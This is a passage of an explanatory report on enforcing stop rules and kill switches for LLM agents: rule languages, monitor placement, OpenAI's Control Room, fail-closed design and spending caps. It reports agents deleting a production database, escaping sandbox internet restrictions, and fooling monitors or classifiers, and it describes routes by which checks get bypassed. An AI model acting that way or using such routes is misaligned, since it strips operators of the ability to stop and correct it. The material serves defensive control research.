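| Finish eventually | Inconclusive, true | No |
| Log every deletion eventually | Inconclusive only | No |

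A monitor for the last rule would never report anything, even though the rule looks reasonable in a policy document. It can't report a violation, because the agent might still log any unlogged deletions, and it can't report that the rule is satisfied, because the agent might later delete something without logging it. A four-valued variant divides the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false", so it can at least report that a log entry is still missing. To trigger a stop, the rule needs a deadline, such as "log every deletion before the next one".

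A monitor that is working properly can return an inconclusive verdict, and under a rule such as the backup rule the agent may then carry on with its other work. A missing answer, by contrast, makes the check fail closed.

### A rule language for agents

Few operators will write temporal logic. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for rules on language-model agents, built for the agent framework LangChain. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no tests, and an enforcement, which is what happens if all the tests come out true. The backup rule would look like this:

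```
rule @backup_before_delete
trigger DeleteRows
check !backup_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the check line describes the forbidden situation, and the run stops if the agent asks to delete rows when there is no verified backup. `backup_verified` is an ordinary Python function that receives the user's request and the history of the run, which gives it the memory the rule needs. Most of the difficulty is in writing this function, since the language only organises the rule.

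A rule can name three other enforcements: requiring the user to approve the action, carrying out a predefined action, and having the model examine its own plan and choose a better step. The last is not a hard constraint, because the model again decides what happens.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For a coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as uploading sensitive files, and wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, covering 58 programs, the code did not contain the requested fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of the programs, consistent with the paper's claim of more than 90 percent.

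Without the rules, a household robot agent completed as many as 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in one category. With the rules in force, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and slightly fewer safe tasks. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

These results show that the language can express useful rules and that the software applies them. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen risks, because the rule writers already had descriptions of the dangers in the test. Evaluating the predicates took little time, averaging 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot agent, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. Waiting for a person's approval or a model's self-examination would take far longer.

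The team also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. On cases o1 had not seen as examples, its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code. They prevented five of the eight traffic violations. The result for the robot agent is unclear. The paper gives 95.56 percent as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases caught, but it also reports a recall of 70.96 percent. Recall is the share of risky cases caught, so the two figures conflict.

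Some of the generated rules were too narrow. One protected only the configuration files that had appeared in its examples, and another enforced a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent harmful spills, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A person could easily make the same mistakes, and a rule with either fault runs without any error message.

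### Where in the loop each rule belongs

The backup rule has to act before a deletion, but other rules depend on information that exists only during or after an action. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on agents in regulated industries, proposes four enforcement points:

- A pre-action gate checks a request before the harness carries it out. The backup rule belongs here.
- An action-time monitor watches an action in progress, such as a long deletion that is removing more rows than expected.
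- A post-action auditor checks completed actions. If a provider reports the price of a call only afterwards, the spending total has to be updated here.
- An escalation router sends a decision to a person, as with deletions above 1,000 rows, and takes into account how long the action can still be reversed.

Besanson assigns hard constraints to the first two points, because a check after the action can only record the damage. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, the system never violated a hard constraint as long as the predicates were exact, a result that follows almost directly from the design. When he made the predicates or the enforcement unreliable in further runs, violations rose with the error rate. Besanson states explicitly that this arrangement does not guarantee safety. If a predicate misses a class of harmful actions, the operator still gets a complete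 audit trail, but it records checks against the wrong rule.

### When nobody has written a specification

A user who types "clean up my disk" hasn't specified which files matter or which steps need permission. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses a language model to derive a specification from the user's request. One model call turns the request into a formal goal. A second breaks the goal into an ordered plan and lists dangerous inputs to block. Each step in the plan has a precondition (what must hold before it) and a postcondition (what holds after it). A conventional logic program then checks every action the agent proposes against the plan.

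They tested the system on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77 to 39 percent, and the helpfulness rating rose. The average time per task increased from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds. Of 1,081 proposed actions, the checker sent back 27 percent for revision, mostly because the agent proposed a step too early or tried to declare the task finished too soon. It rejected only 0.9 percent as dangerous.

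Some of the gain could come from better planning rather than from the checker. The plans came from o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which was the agent in both conditions according to the paper. The unverified agent had no such plan. Giving the agent the plan without the checks would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include that condition.

RefineAct also falls short of a hard constraint. When the checker sends an action back, the agent has three attempts to correct it. If all three fail, the harness carries out the last proposed action anyway, unless it is a declaration that the task is finished. Agents corrected themselves in 198 of 292 cases. Most of the failures were premature declarations, but the paper doesn't report how many unapproved actions went ahead.

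The larger risk is that the derived specification doesn't match the request, as happens in the paper's own example. The user asks the agent to transfer 500 dollars to Alice if the balance exceeds 1,000 dollars. The formal goal includes the threshold, but the printed plan requires only that the balance is *known* before the transfer. An agent that found a balance of 600 dollars would meet that precondition, and the only remaining safeguard would be the plan's step asking the user to confirm the transfer. Batole and colleagues name unfaithful specifications as the main internal threat to their results, since the checker enforces whatever the model wrote.

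In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck of the field, which suggests that the problem is general. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such translations are usually valid in form, so a syntax check catches few of the serious errors. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, so these percentages may change considerably. A single stop rule is also easier to translate than a planning problem. Even so, a person should at least read a generated rule and test it on a few good and bad traces before relying on it.

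### Events that never reach the monitor

A monitor applies its rule only to the events it receives. Schneider notes that his two-state automaton prevents messages after a file read only if every way of sending a message counts as a "send" event. Some of those ways may be hidden deep in the system, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

For the clean-up agent, the obvious form of *delete* is the database command DELETE, but the agent could also drop the whole table, overwrite the rows with blanks, restore an old copy over the new one, or write and run a script that does any of these in a single tool call. At PocketOS, the agent destroyed the production database with a request to the cloud provider, so a monitor that checked only database commands would have missed it. RefineAct's list of dangerous inputs has the same weakness, because it looks for fixed strings such as "rm -rf"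 and misses commands that delete the same files but are written differently.

Lengthening a list of forbidden commands helps only until someone finds another way to do the same thing. It is usually safer to define the event by its effect or to permit a few commands and forbid the rest. For example, the database could report how many rows a command would delete. A list of permitted commands still has gaps if one of them can run arbitrary code.

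### An exact proxy or a fallible classifier

Some rules depend on what a message means, such as an operator's instruction to a customer-service agent, "Do not mislead the customer." In Schneider's automata, a program must be able to compute every test on an event, with a definite yes or no for every input. No such test exists for whether a message is misleading. That can depend on what the message omits, what the customer already believes or what the company plans to do, and most of that is not in the trace.

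One option is to enforce a narrower rule that code can check exactly, such as requiring any refund amount in a message to equal the amount in the order database. The check runs almost instantly, gives the same answer every time, and doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent writes. Programmers can test it on past messages and explain any stop it causes. But it doesn't catch a false delivery date, and an agent that avoids mentioning amounts will always pass.

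Exact checks also stop harmless actions, because they detect only a proxy for harm. In the AgentSpec coding test, human reviewers approved 58 of the 333 flagged programs as harmless, including all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialization, a risky way of loading stored data. Those 24 programs did use the risky method, but the one program the paper describes used it only to load a predefined, harmless object.

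The other option is a classifier, typically a second language model that reads each message and labels it as misleading or not. It can detect a false delivery date, a half-truth or a wording that nobody anticipated. It will also miss some misleading messages and flag some honest ones, and since the agent writes the text it reads, the agent may be able to word a misleading message so that it passes. False alarms are a particular problem when violations are rare. If one message in 1,000 is misleading, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest messages will produce about ten false alarms for every misleading message.

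The exact proxy is better for a hard stop when serious harm can only happen through a few identifiable actions, such as a payment or a deletion. The classifier is more useful where harm can take many forms and a mistaken flag causes little disruption, for example if the harness holds the message for a person to review instead of ending the run. An operator can use both, as long as the classifier's approval never overrides the exact check.

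Sometimes the operator can change the task so that checking the rule no longer requires interpreting what the agent wrote. For example, if the agent can mention refunds only by choosing a template, and the harness fills in the amount from the order database, the agent cannot misstate the refund amount.

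## Placing the check outside the system's reach

The backup rule takes only a few lines of code, which the operator can run in the harness, in a gateway in front of the database or in the database itself. Where the code runs determines which deletions reach the monitor and whether the agent could change it or switch it off.

### The reference monitor

The classic requirements for such a check come from a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson. A reference monitor decides whether a program may carry out an operation, such as reading a file. It has to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An operator can turn each requirement into a question about an agent:

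- **Always invoked:** Can the agent get the same result by a route that the check doesn't cover? For the customer database, that might be a second connection, the cloud provider's controls, a scheduled script or another agent with wider permissions.
- **Tamper-proof:** Can the agent use the permissions it already has to edit the check's code, its settings or the data it relies on? If the limit of 1,000 rows is in a file in the agent's working folder, the answer is yes.
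- **Small enough to verify:** Could someone read all the code that the check depends on, test it thoroughly and review every change?

These requirements can conflict, because covering more routes usually takes more code. A gateway that recognises every command that could delete a row would be a long program with many places for mistakes. Removing the delete permission from the agent's database account takes one setting and also covers any script that uses the account.

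Large monitoring systems are hard to verify even for their makers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### From the model's context to the hardware

A check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent can usually influence it more easily. The table starts with the model and moves outwards.

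| Place | What it sees | What it can stop | What it misses | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model context | The instructions and as much of the history as fits | Nothing by force; the model may choose to stop | Rules lost or overlooked during a long run | At the model's next response, if at all |
| Harness loop | Tool calls, their results and the model's text | The next tool call or model query | What a script does once it is running; agents in other harnesses | Before the next step |
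| Tool gateway | Every request sent through it, from any agent | One request, or all requests from one agent | Requests by other routes; work a tool has already accepted | Before the request goes through, or after a person's approval |
| Credentials | Which identity wants access, and to what | Further access under that identity | Harmful use of granted permissions; sessions already open | At the next access check, or when the credential expires |
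| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | Access outside the permitted set, or the whole process | The purpose of a permitted action; work on other machines | At the attempted access |
| Service that runs the model | Each request for output, and the job it belongs to | All further model output for a job | Scripts already running; models run elsewhere | At the next request, plus any caching delay |
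| Hardware | Computing load, network traffic and other machine signals | A machine or a whole cluster | Which task a computation serves | Potentially at once |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. It suggests repeating critical instructions during long runs, in case compression of the model's context removes them, but adds "do not rely on prompting alone" (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*).

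**Harness loop.** The harness has access to the next request and the history, which is enough to enforce the backup rule and the call limit. The code that ended all of Munirathinam's runs was in the harness. A monitor at this level can also assess behaviour that requires judgement. OpenAI built one that reviews a long-running model's whole trajectory for signs that it is bypassing a constraint. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

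However, the harness is often within the agent's reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. If the user can edit the harness's settings from the command line, the agent probably can too.

A tool gateway is a server between agents and their tools, so one set of rules can cover agents with different harnesses. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends using one to look for sudden spikes in calls, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials. National cyber agencies from five countries want central policy decision points for each action, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. But agents can bypass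 the gateway unless the tools refuse requests from anywhere else. A customer database, for example, would have to reject a direct connection from the agent.

An agent needs passwords, keys or access tokens to use other systems, and an operator can withdraw them without understanding what the agent is doing. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

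Withdrawal works best if the agent had little access to begin with. The same agencies' *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises never granting agents broad or unrestricted access. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and keeping its credentials as short-lived as is workable. It also suggests a proxy that adds the credential to each request, so the agent never holds a key it could copy. In the database example, the harness could grant the delete permission only after verifying the backup. The database would then reject an early deletion even if the agent found a way around the harness.

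**Operating-system sandbox.** A sandbox restricts the files, processes and network connections available to the agent. The NCSC ranks network restrictions in four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model running locally. Its similar scale for isolating computation ends with dedicated hardware. A sandbox can enforce "never connect to the billing server" but not the backup rule, because it can't distinguish a harmless query from a deletion sent over a permitted database connection. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and recommends several layers of isolation.

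An external check constrains only the actions that pass through it, and capable agents have acted outside their intended boundaries in tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did so in July 2026.

The service that runs the model can stop an agent by refusing to return new output, because the agent can't choose its next action without it. This works whatever harness or tools the agent uses, but only on the provider's own machines. As a Gulf News opinion piece notes, control over one service does not extend to copies of a model that others run independently.

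Much of the work on hardware checks is still at the proposal stage. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has proposed real-time kill switches in AI clusters, signals for detecting abnormal behaviour and secure execution paths in processors. IT Brew describes Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, as hardware-level protection meant to quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. Cutting off a whole machine would be hard for an agent to prevent, but it would also stop everyone else's work on that machine.

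An operator can put checks in several of these places at once. For the clean-up, the database account could enforce the backup rule, the gateway could count deleted rows, and the harness could count tool calls. The company that hosts the model could cut off its output if all three checks fail.

### A safety flag that changes nothing

Even a well-placed check has no effect if the software ignores its result. Wang (2026) calls this the enforcement gap in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, a single-author preprint from Fudan University. The paper focuses on Reflexion, a design in which the model drafts, reviews and then revises a plan. If the review flags a step as unsafe, the standard loop records the flag and carries on.

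Wang found the same advisory default in four other agent frameworks (ReAct, Tree-of-Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain), probably because their developers added self-review to improve the quality of the work rather than as a security mechanism.

Wang planted a harmful step in agents' plans and compared two versions of the loop that used the same reviewer. One version only logged the safety flag, while the other ended the run. Wang then used two language models to judge whether the agents had achieved the harmful goal.

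| Test | Attacks that succeeded, flag only logged | Attacks that succeeded, flag ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Five closed models, 50 tasks | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
| Separate pooled set, with open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Five closed models, 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Grok-4.3 within the 200 tasks | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% |
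| Grok-4 within AgentDojo | 76.8% | 47.3% |

Part of the reduction follows from the scoring, because Wang counted every halted run as a failed attack. A loop that halted every run would have scored perfectly, so false trips matter too. With the flag enforced, the loop halted at most one of 50 harmless tasks for each of the five closed models.

The two Grok results have a different cause. The reviewer's verdict was often in a form the software couldn't read as safe or unsafe, so the run continued.

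Wang also gives a formula for the attack success rate. Let p_d be the probability that the reviewer flags an attack, and p_e the probability that the software halts after a flag. The system then halts an attack with probability p_d × p_e, and Wang concludes that the attack success rate must be at least 1 − p_d × p_e. A better reviewer therefore makes no difference if p_e is zero.

That last point is right, but the measurements don't fit the formula. Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71. With p_e near zero, almost every attack should have succeeded, yet only 48.3 percent did in the pooled set. With the flag enforced, at least 29 percent should have succeeded, but only 10.8 percent did. The formula assumes that every attack succeeds unless the software halts it, and many planted steps probably failed for other reasons. Wang attributes the gap in the advisory condition to agents that occasionally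 stopped on their own, but to fit the formula they would have had to stop after nearly three-quarters of the flags. The comparison between the two loops is better evidence than the formula.

It also covers a demanding attack, in which the attacker can write directly into the agent's plan. When the harmful text arrived in tool output, only 1.8 percent of attacks succeeded, even with the flag ignored. For the five frameworks, Wang measured only the advisory mode, in which the attack success rate ranged from 50 percent for ReAct to 83 percent for LangChain.

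Acting on the flag doesn't make the reviewer reliable either. An attacker who could adapt to the defence got past it more than half the time. When another company's model was the reviewer, 10.3 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.5 percent under self-review, although all the failures under the outside reviewer came from one of the three models tested.

In a similar case at OpenAI in September 2026, a research model got around the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI's account mentions "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

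### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off model output for any job on its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Any job in which models act as agents also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.
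2. Whenever the job needs model output, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorisation, and generates output only if it does.
4. To end the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

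OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes frequently. The inference layer has fewer, more uniform code paths, which makes the check easier to verify, and a bug in one researcher's code can't disable it. The check is always invoked only if every model runs through these engines. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

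The identifiers also allow smaller stops. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then reviewed the workloads one by one. With Control Room, it can end one job and leave the others running.

OpenAI says that model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop instruction. The delay comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which helps the system handle the volume of requests. A job can keep receiving output until its cached authorisation expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, but the current delay is long enough for serious damage, since the PocketOS agent deleted a production database in nine seconds.

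The delay before anyone orders a stop can be much longer. Under OpenAI's rules, responders must pause an activity if they can't prove within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, SecurityWeek reports. If they take the full 30 minutes, the cache accounts for about 2 percent of the total delay. Automation can shorten the wait. According to The Insider, a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order Control Room to stop a run.

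That still requires the monitor to detect the problem. Axios described a test in which Anthropic ran ten trials of each of 40 simulated attacks against its own monitoring. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in every trial and missed 20 in every trial. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary failures, let alone for OpenAI's system.

Control Room refuses a job new model output but does not shut the job down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research process may keep running without that output, so a script the model has already started could continue if it needs nothing more from the model. The refusal applies to every model and engine that uses the same job identifier, so it can reach several agents working on one job. OpenAI's public products are outside the system and have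 their own procedures for taking models down.

The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. According to CIOL, the company has not published independent test results, how many jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were caused by false alerts.

### Fail open or fail closed

Control Room fails closed, so the engines reject all requests while the service is unavailable. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier-model research when it was announced, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

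Placing the check outside the agent's reach makes the agent less available. If an agent needs permission from a service that works 99.9 percent of the time, and the check fails closed, the agent is blocked for almost nine hours a year. If it needs permission from three such services that fail independently, it is blocked for about 26 hours. A fail-open check would let the agent continue during those hours, but the rule would not be enforced.

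ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* documents a design with the opposite priority. It is for catching triggers that start an agent far too often. The software writes an audit record before each conversation, but a problem with the record never interrupts the user. A separate job reads the records once a day. By default, a 24-hour period counts as runaway only if the trigger has fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records. This suits a customer-service agent whose main fault would be starting too many conversations, but it would not stop a deletion that takes seconds. After the incidents of summer 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

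Whether a system should fail closed (block actions when the check fails) or fail open (allow them) depends on whether wrongly blocking an action or wrongly permitting it would do more harm. Deleting old customer records can wait until morning, so the clean-up should fail closed before any deletion. It can fail open for a harmless query, such as listing the tables. An agent that keeps an essential service running is a harder case, because blocking it can also cause harm.

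The risk of deliberate interference strengthens the case for failing closed. If a check fails open, anyone who can crash it can disable the rule. An agent might crash it by accident, by sending more requests than the check can handle. If the check fails closed, the same crash stops useful work but doesn't let a forbidden action through.

An unreadable verdict raises the same issue, and the loop in Wang's tests failed open when it received one. Wang trained a small model to interpret unclear reviews and decide whether to halt. In these cases, attacks succeeded 15.0 percent of the time with a simple rule-based reader and 0.71 percent with the model. However, the model also halted every harmless task for one type of unclear review. A simpler remedy is to accept only a clear "safe" and stop on anything else, though this causes more false trips if the reviewer often writes unclear verdicts.

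Permission that expires is often safer than a command to stop, because the agent continues if the network loses the command. A credential valid for ten minutes lapses unless someone renews it. A longer period lets the agent keep working through short outages but also delays a stop, and any limit on the damage has to allow for that delay.

### Work that continues after the stop

Suppose that by midnight the clean-up agent has started a sub-agent on another server to handle a second table. It has also launched a deletion script on the database server and scheduled another deletion for 3 a.m. Ten minutes later the operator decides to stop the run. The result depends on what the operator cuts off:

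| What the operator cuts off | Sub-agent on another server | Script already running | Deletion scheduled for 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent's process | Continues | Probably continues | Runs |
| Model output for this job | Stops at its next request, if it shares the job's identifier | Continues | Runs, unless it needs a model |
| Network access for the main agent's machine | Continues | Probably continues | Runs, if the scheduler is elsewhere |
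| The agent's database credentials | Can't open new connections with them | May continue in an open session | Fails, if it uses them |

The NCSC advises that operators should always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may take more than stopping its main process. They may also have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model. Keeping these parts separate from the start helps, and the NCSC recommends separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

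Even those cuts may leave queued work in place. The scheduled deletion is an ordinary database job, so the operator has to find and cancel it in the scheduler. The agent may also start again. A ServiceNow support post advises administrators to deactivate or delete an agent's trigger so that it doesn't fire again while they investigate. Switching off the agent's status only prevents new runs, so stopping a current run requires a separate command.

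If the agent has also paid for extra backup storage, none of the cuts in the table will reverse the payment. Gulf News makes the same point with a payment example. Stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system, so someone has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

An operator can cancel delegated work only if there is a record of it. The harness can attach the run's identifier to every sub-agent, scheduled job and payment as the agent creates it, and keep a list of them where the agent can't edit it. Sub-agents should also get their own credentials, with permissions no wider than the parent's and the same expiry time. Any sub-agent the operator misses will then lose access when its credentials expire.

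## Choosing limits and thresholds

The operator of the database clean-up guessed the limits of 200 tool calls and 20 dollars. If a limit is too loose, a failed run keeps spending money, and if it is too tight, the harness stops runs that are working properly. Better limits would allow for retries, the delay before a stop takes effect, and mistakes in the check itself.

### Caps on attempts, tokens, money and time

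A hard cap is the easiest stopping rule to enforce because it needs little more than a counter. But each counter detects only some of the ways a run can get out of control.

| Cap on | What it ends | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or tool calls | An agent that keeps repeating a step | One call that runs for hours |
| Tokens | Long reasoning over a growing history | Charges from paid tools |
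| Money | Heavy use of expensive models and services | A cheap loop; charges that arrive late |
| Time | A tool that hangs | Damage done in seconds |

Most operators will need several kinds of limit. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, DeepSeek's harness caps the number of rounds but has no overall limit on tokens, price or elapsed time, so one very long round could cost almost any amount.

If the harness compares the bill with the limit only between attempts, an agent with one dollar left can start an attempt that costs five. Bhardwaj and colleagues enforce their ceilings during attempts as well as between them. However, they let the check on whether the work is done run past the time limit, because cutting it short would leave the run without a verdict.

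Agents complete fewer tasks under a tight cap. In the coding experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a November preprint, an enforced token cap cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of tasks solved fell by 20 percentage points. Under the cap, telling the agents their budget helped no more than a placebo sentence. The placebo raised the share solved by 7.2 points over saying nothing, which the researchers had not expected. Putting a token cap in the prompt may therefore be of little use. The backup rule is different, because it tells the agent what to do first.

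### The worst case when tasks can restart

Harnesses often split a large job into tasks that depend on one another. Suppose the company also archives its old records in three successive tasks, which extract the records, convert them, and load them into the archive. If loading fails because the conversion was faulty, the harness has to rerun the conversion even though it had already finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a repair.

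A repair gives the restarted tasks their full number of attempts again, since otherwise they might have none left. The total can therefore exceed the sum of the tasks' limits. If task *v* may make m_v attempts and the whole run may make R repairs, the bound is:

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

The run consists of a first pass and at most R further passes, one after each repair, and no task can exceed its own limit in any pass. If three tasks have limits of 3, 5 and 4 attempts and R is 2, the worst case is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. If the harness also caps each attempt at 50 cents, the run can't cost more than 18 dollars. The operator can calculate both maximums before the run starts.

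The bound is deliberately loose. A repair restarts only the chosen task and the tasks that depend on it, so if both repairs restart the conversion, they rerun only conversion and loading, and the worst case is 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 attempts.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the run ends by tracking the number of repairs left and the number of attempts left in the current pass. Every attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A repair may raise it again, but only by lowering the number of repairs left, which never rises. The proof assumes that no task is waiting for a person's approval and that each attempt ends, so the harness still needs a time limit.

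It also requires one repair budget for the whole run. Suppose a harness instead gives tasks P and Q one repair each, lets each restart the other, and restores all of a task's budgets when it restarts:

1. P fails and uses its repair to restart Q. P has no repairs left, and Q has one.
2. Q fails and uses its repair to restart P, which gives P its repair back.
3. P fails and restarts Q, which gives Q its repair back. The counters now stand where they stood after step 1.

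The two tasks can go on like this forever without either exceeding its budget, because a restart restores the repair budget. Separate budgets that restarts could not restore would also run out eventually, but a single shared counter is easier to get right and gives a simpler bound.

The repair count also has to survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness reads it from a saved log, because a count held in memory would return to zero on every restart. When they removed this safeguard to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test run never finished.

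A proven bound on attempts does not show whether the attempts are useful. One of their own loops used all its allowed attempts on every run because the agent process was returning empty output, and the harness recorded each run as correctly halted.

### Deriving a cap from a tolerable risk

More attempts also mean more chances to do harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) offers a formula for the largest cap that keeps this risk within a chosen tolerance. Let e be the probability that the next attempt causes the harmful event, and h the probability that it ends the run for any reason, the harmful event included. If both stay constant, the probability of harm within K attempts is (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K). For a tolerance ε below e/h, the largest acceptable cap is:

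K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose each tool call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong records and a 1 percent chance of ending the run. Without a cap on calls, the risk for a whole run is about 1 percent. To keep it below 0.5 percent, the operator would have to cap the run at 68 calls. The current limit of 200 calls allows a risk of about 0.87 percent.

Estimating e is the hard part. Even 30,000 calls without a wrong deletion would be barely enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The rates may also change as the cap gets closer, and according to the preprint, a bound calculated under one budget may not hold under another. Kimi K3 responded to a budget warning by saying that it needed to apply its fix quickly, which suggests how that could happen.

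### The margin between the limit and the trip point

If the harness stops the run when the bill shows 20 dollars, the final cost will probably be higher. The bill may be wrong or out of date, and spending continues until the stop takes effect. The trip point, the reading at which the harness orders the stop, has to be lower than the true limit by this margin:

margin = measurement error + rate of change × delay

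Suppose ten agents share the 20-dollar ceiling and together spend 4 dollars a minute. The bill updates once a minute, and model output can continue for 35 seconds after a stop order, as in OpenAI's Control Room, so the delay can reach 95 seconds. In that time the agents spend 4 × 95/60 = 6.33 dollars, so the harness has to order the stop when the bill reaches about 13.67 dollars. If the bill can also understate spending by up to 5 percent, the harness has to order the stop at 0.95 × 13.67, or about 12.98 dollars.

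Nuclear engineers use the same method for the instruments that shut down a reactor. US regulations require these instruments to be set so that automatic protective action corrects a fault before the plant exceeds a safety limit, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (International Society of Automation, 2000) describes the calculation. Engineers first analyze possible accidents, taking the instruments' response time into account, to get an "analytical limit". They then allow for measurement error to get the trip setpoint. In the spending example, $20 is the safety limit, $13.67 the analytical limit and $12.98 the setpoint.

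The setpoint is fixed, but the value at which an instrument trips varies with its measurement error. An earlier draft of the guidance, also titled *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), therefore treats the actual trip point as a random variable. The standard that the NRC endorsed in 2021 calls for an error estimate that covers 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. Where the data are too limited to meet that criterion, engineers have to choose a bounding value and document their reasons.

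An operator could apply the 95/95 criterion to the stopping delay by stopping test runs 59 times and using the longest delay observed. The probability that all 59 delays fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, which is just under 5 percent. The tests would have to resemble real conditions, including a heavily loaded billing system.

Instruments also drift between calibrations. ISA traces its standard to the 1970s, when nuclear plants filed many event reports because their settings hadn't allowed enough for drift. A harness that calculates spending from a stored price list has a similar problem if the provider raises its prices.

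The formula should use the highest plausible spending rate. If the ten agents sometimes spend 10 dollars a minute, the overshoot is 15.83 dollars and the trip point falls to 4.17 dollars, before any allowance for billing errors. Above about 12.60 dollars a minute, the overshoot alone exceeds the ceiling, so no trip point is low enough. The operator then has to slow the agents down, shorten the delay or check spending before it happens.

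### Reserving before spending

When checking beforehand, the harness sets aside the amount an action is expected to use and refuses the action if too little remains. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a preprint on fleets of agents, compares this with a circuit breaker that halts the fleet once observed losses reach a limit. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. With a delay of fifty time steps, they reached 2.2 times the limit, because the breaker registered each loss only after an irreversible action. A shared ledger that reserved the exposure in advance stayed at about 0.48 times the limit for fleets of 10 to 1,000 agents, which is safe but left about half of the permitted exposure unused.

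Separate limits for each agent were sufficient for ten agents, but with 1,000 agents, each within its own limit, the total reached 48 times what the operator could tolerate. An attacker could also split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments that all passed the separate checks. The ledger counted money rather than calls, so it let through only $459,000 of the transfer.

Checking the budget and reserving the cost have to happen as one step. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets, includes 11 in which an agent delegated work to several others at once. In an experiment that reproduced the fault, three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units. All three checked the balance before any had spent anything, so all three passed. They then spent 23 units each, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 runs. When the researchers let only one sub-agent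 check at a time and reserved the cost in advance, none of 30 runs exceeded the cap.

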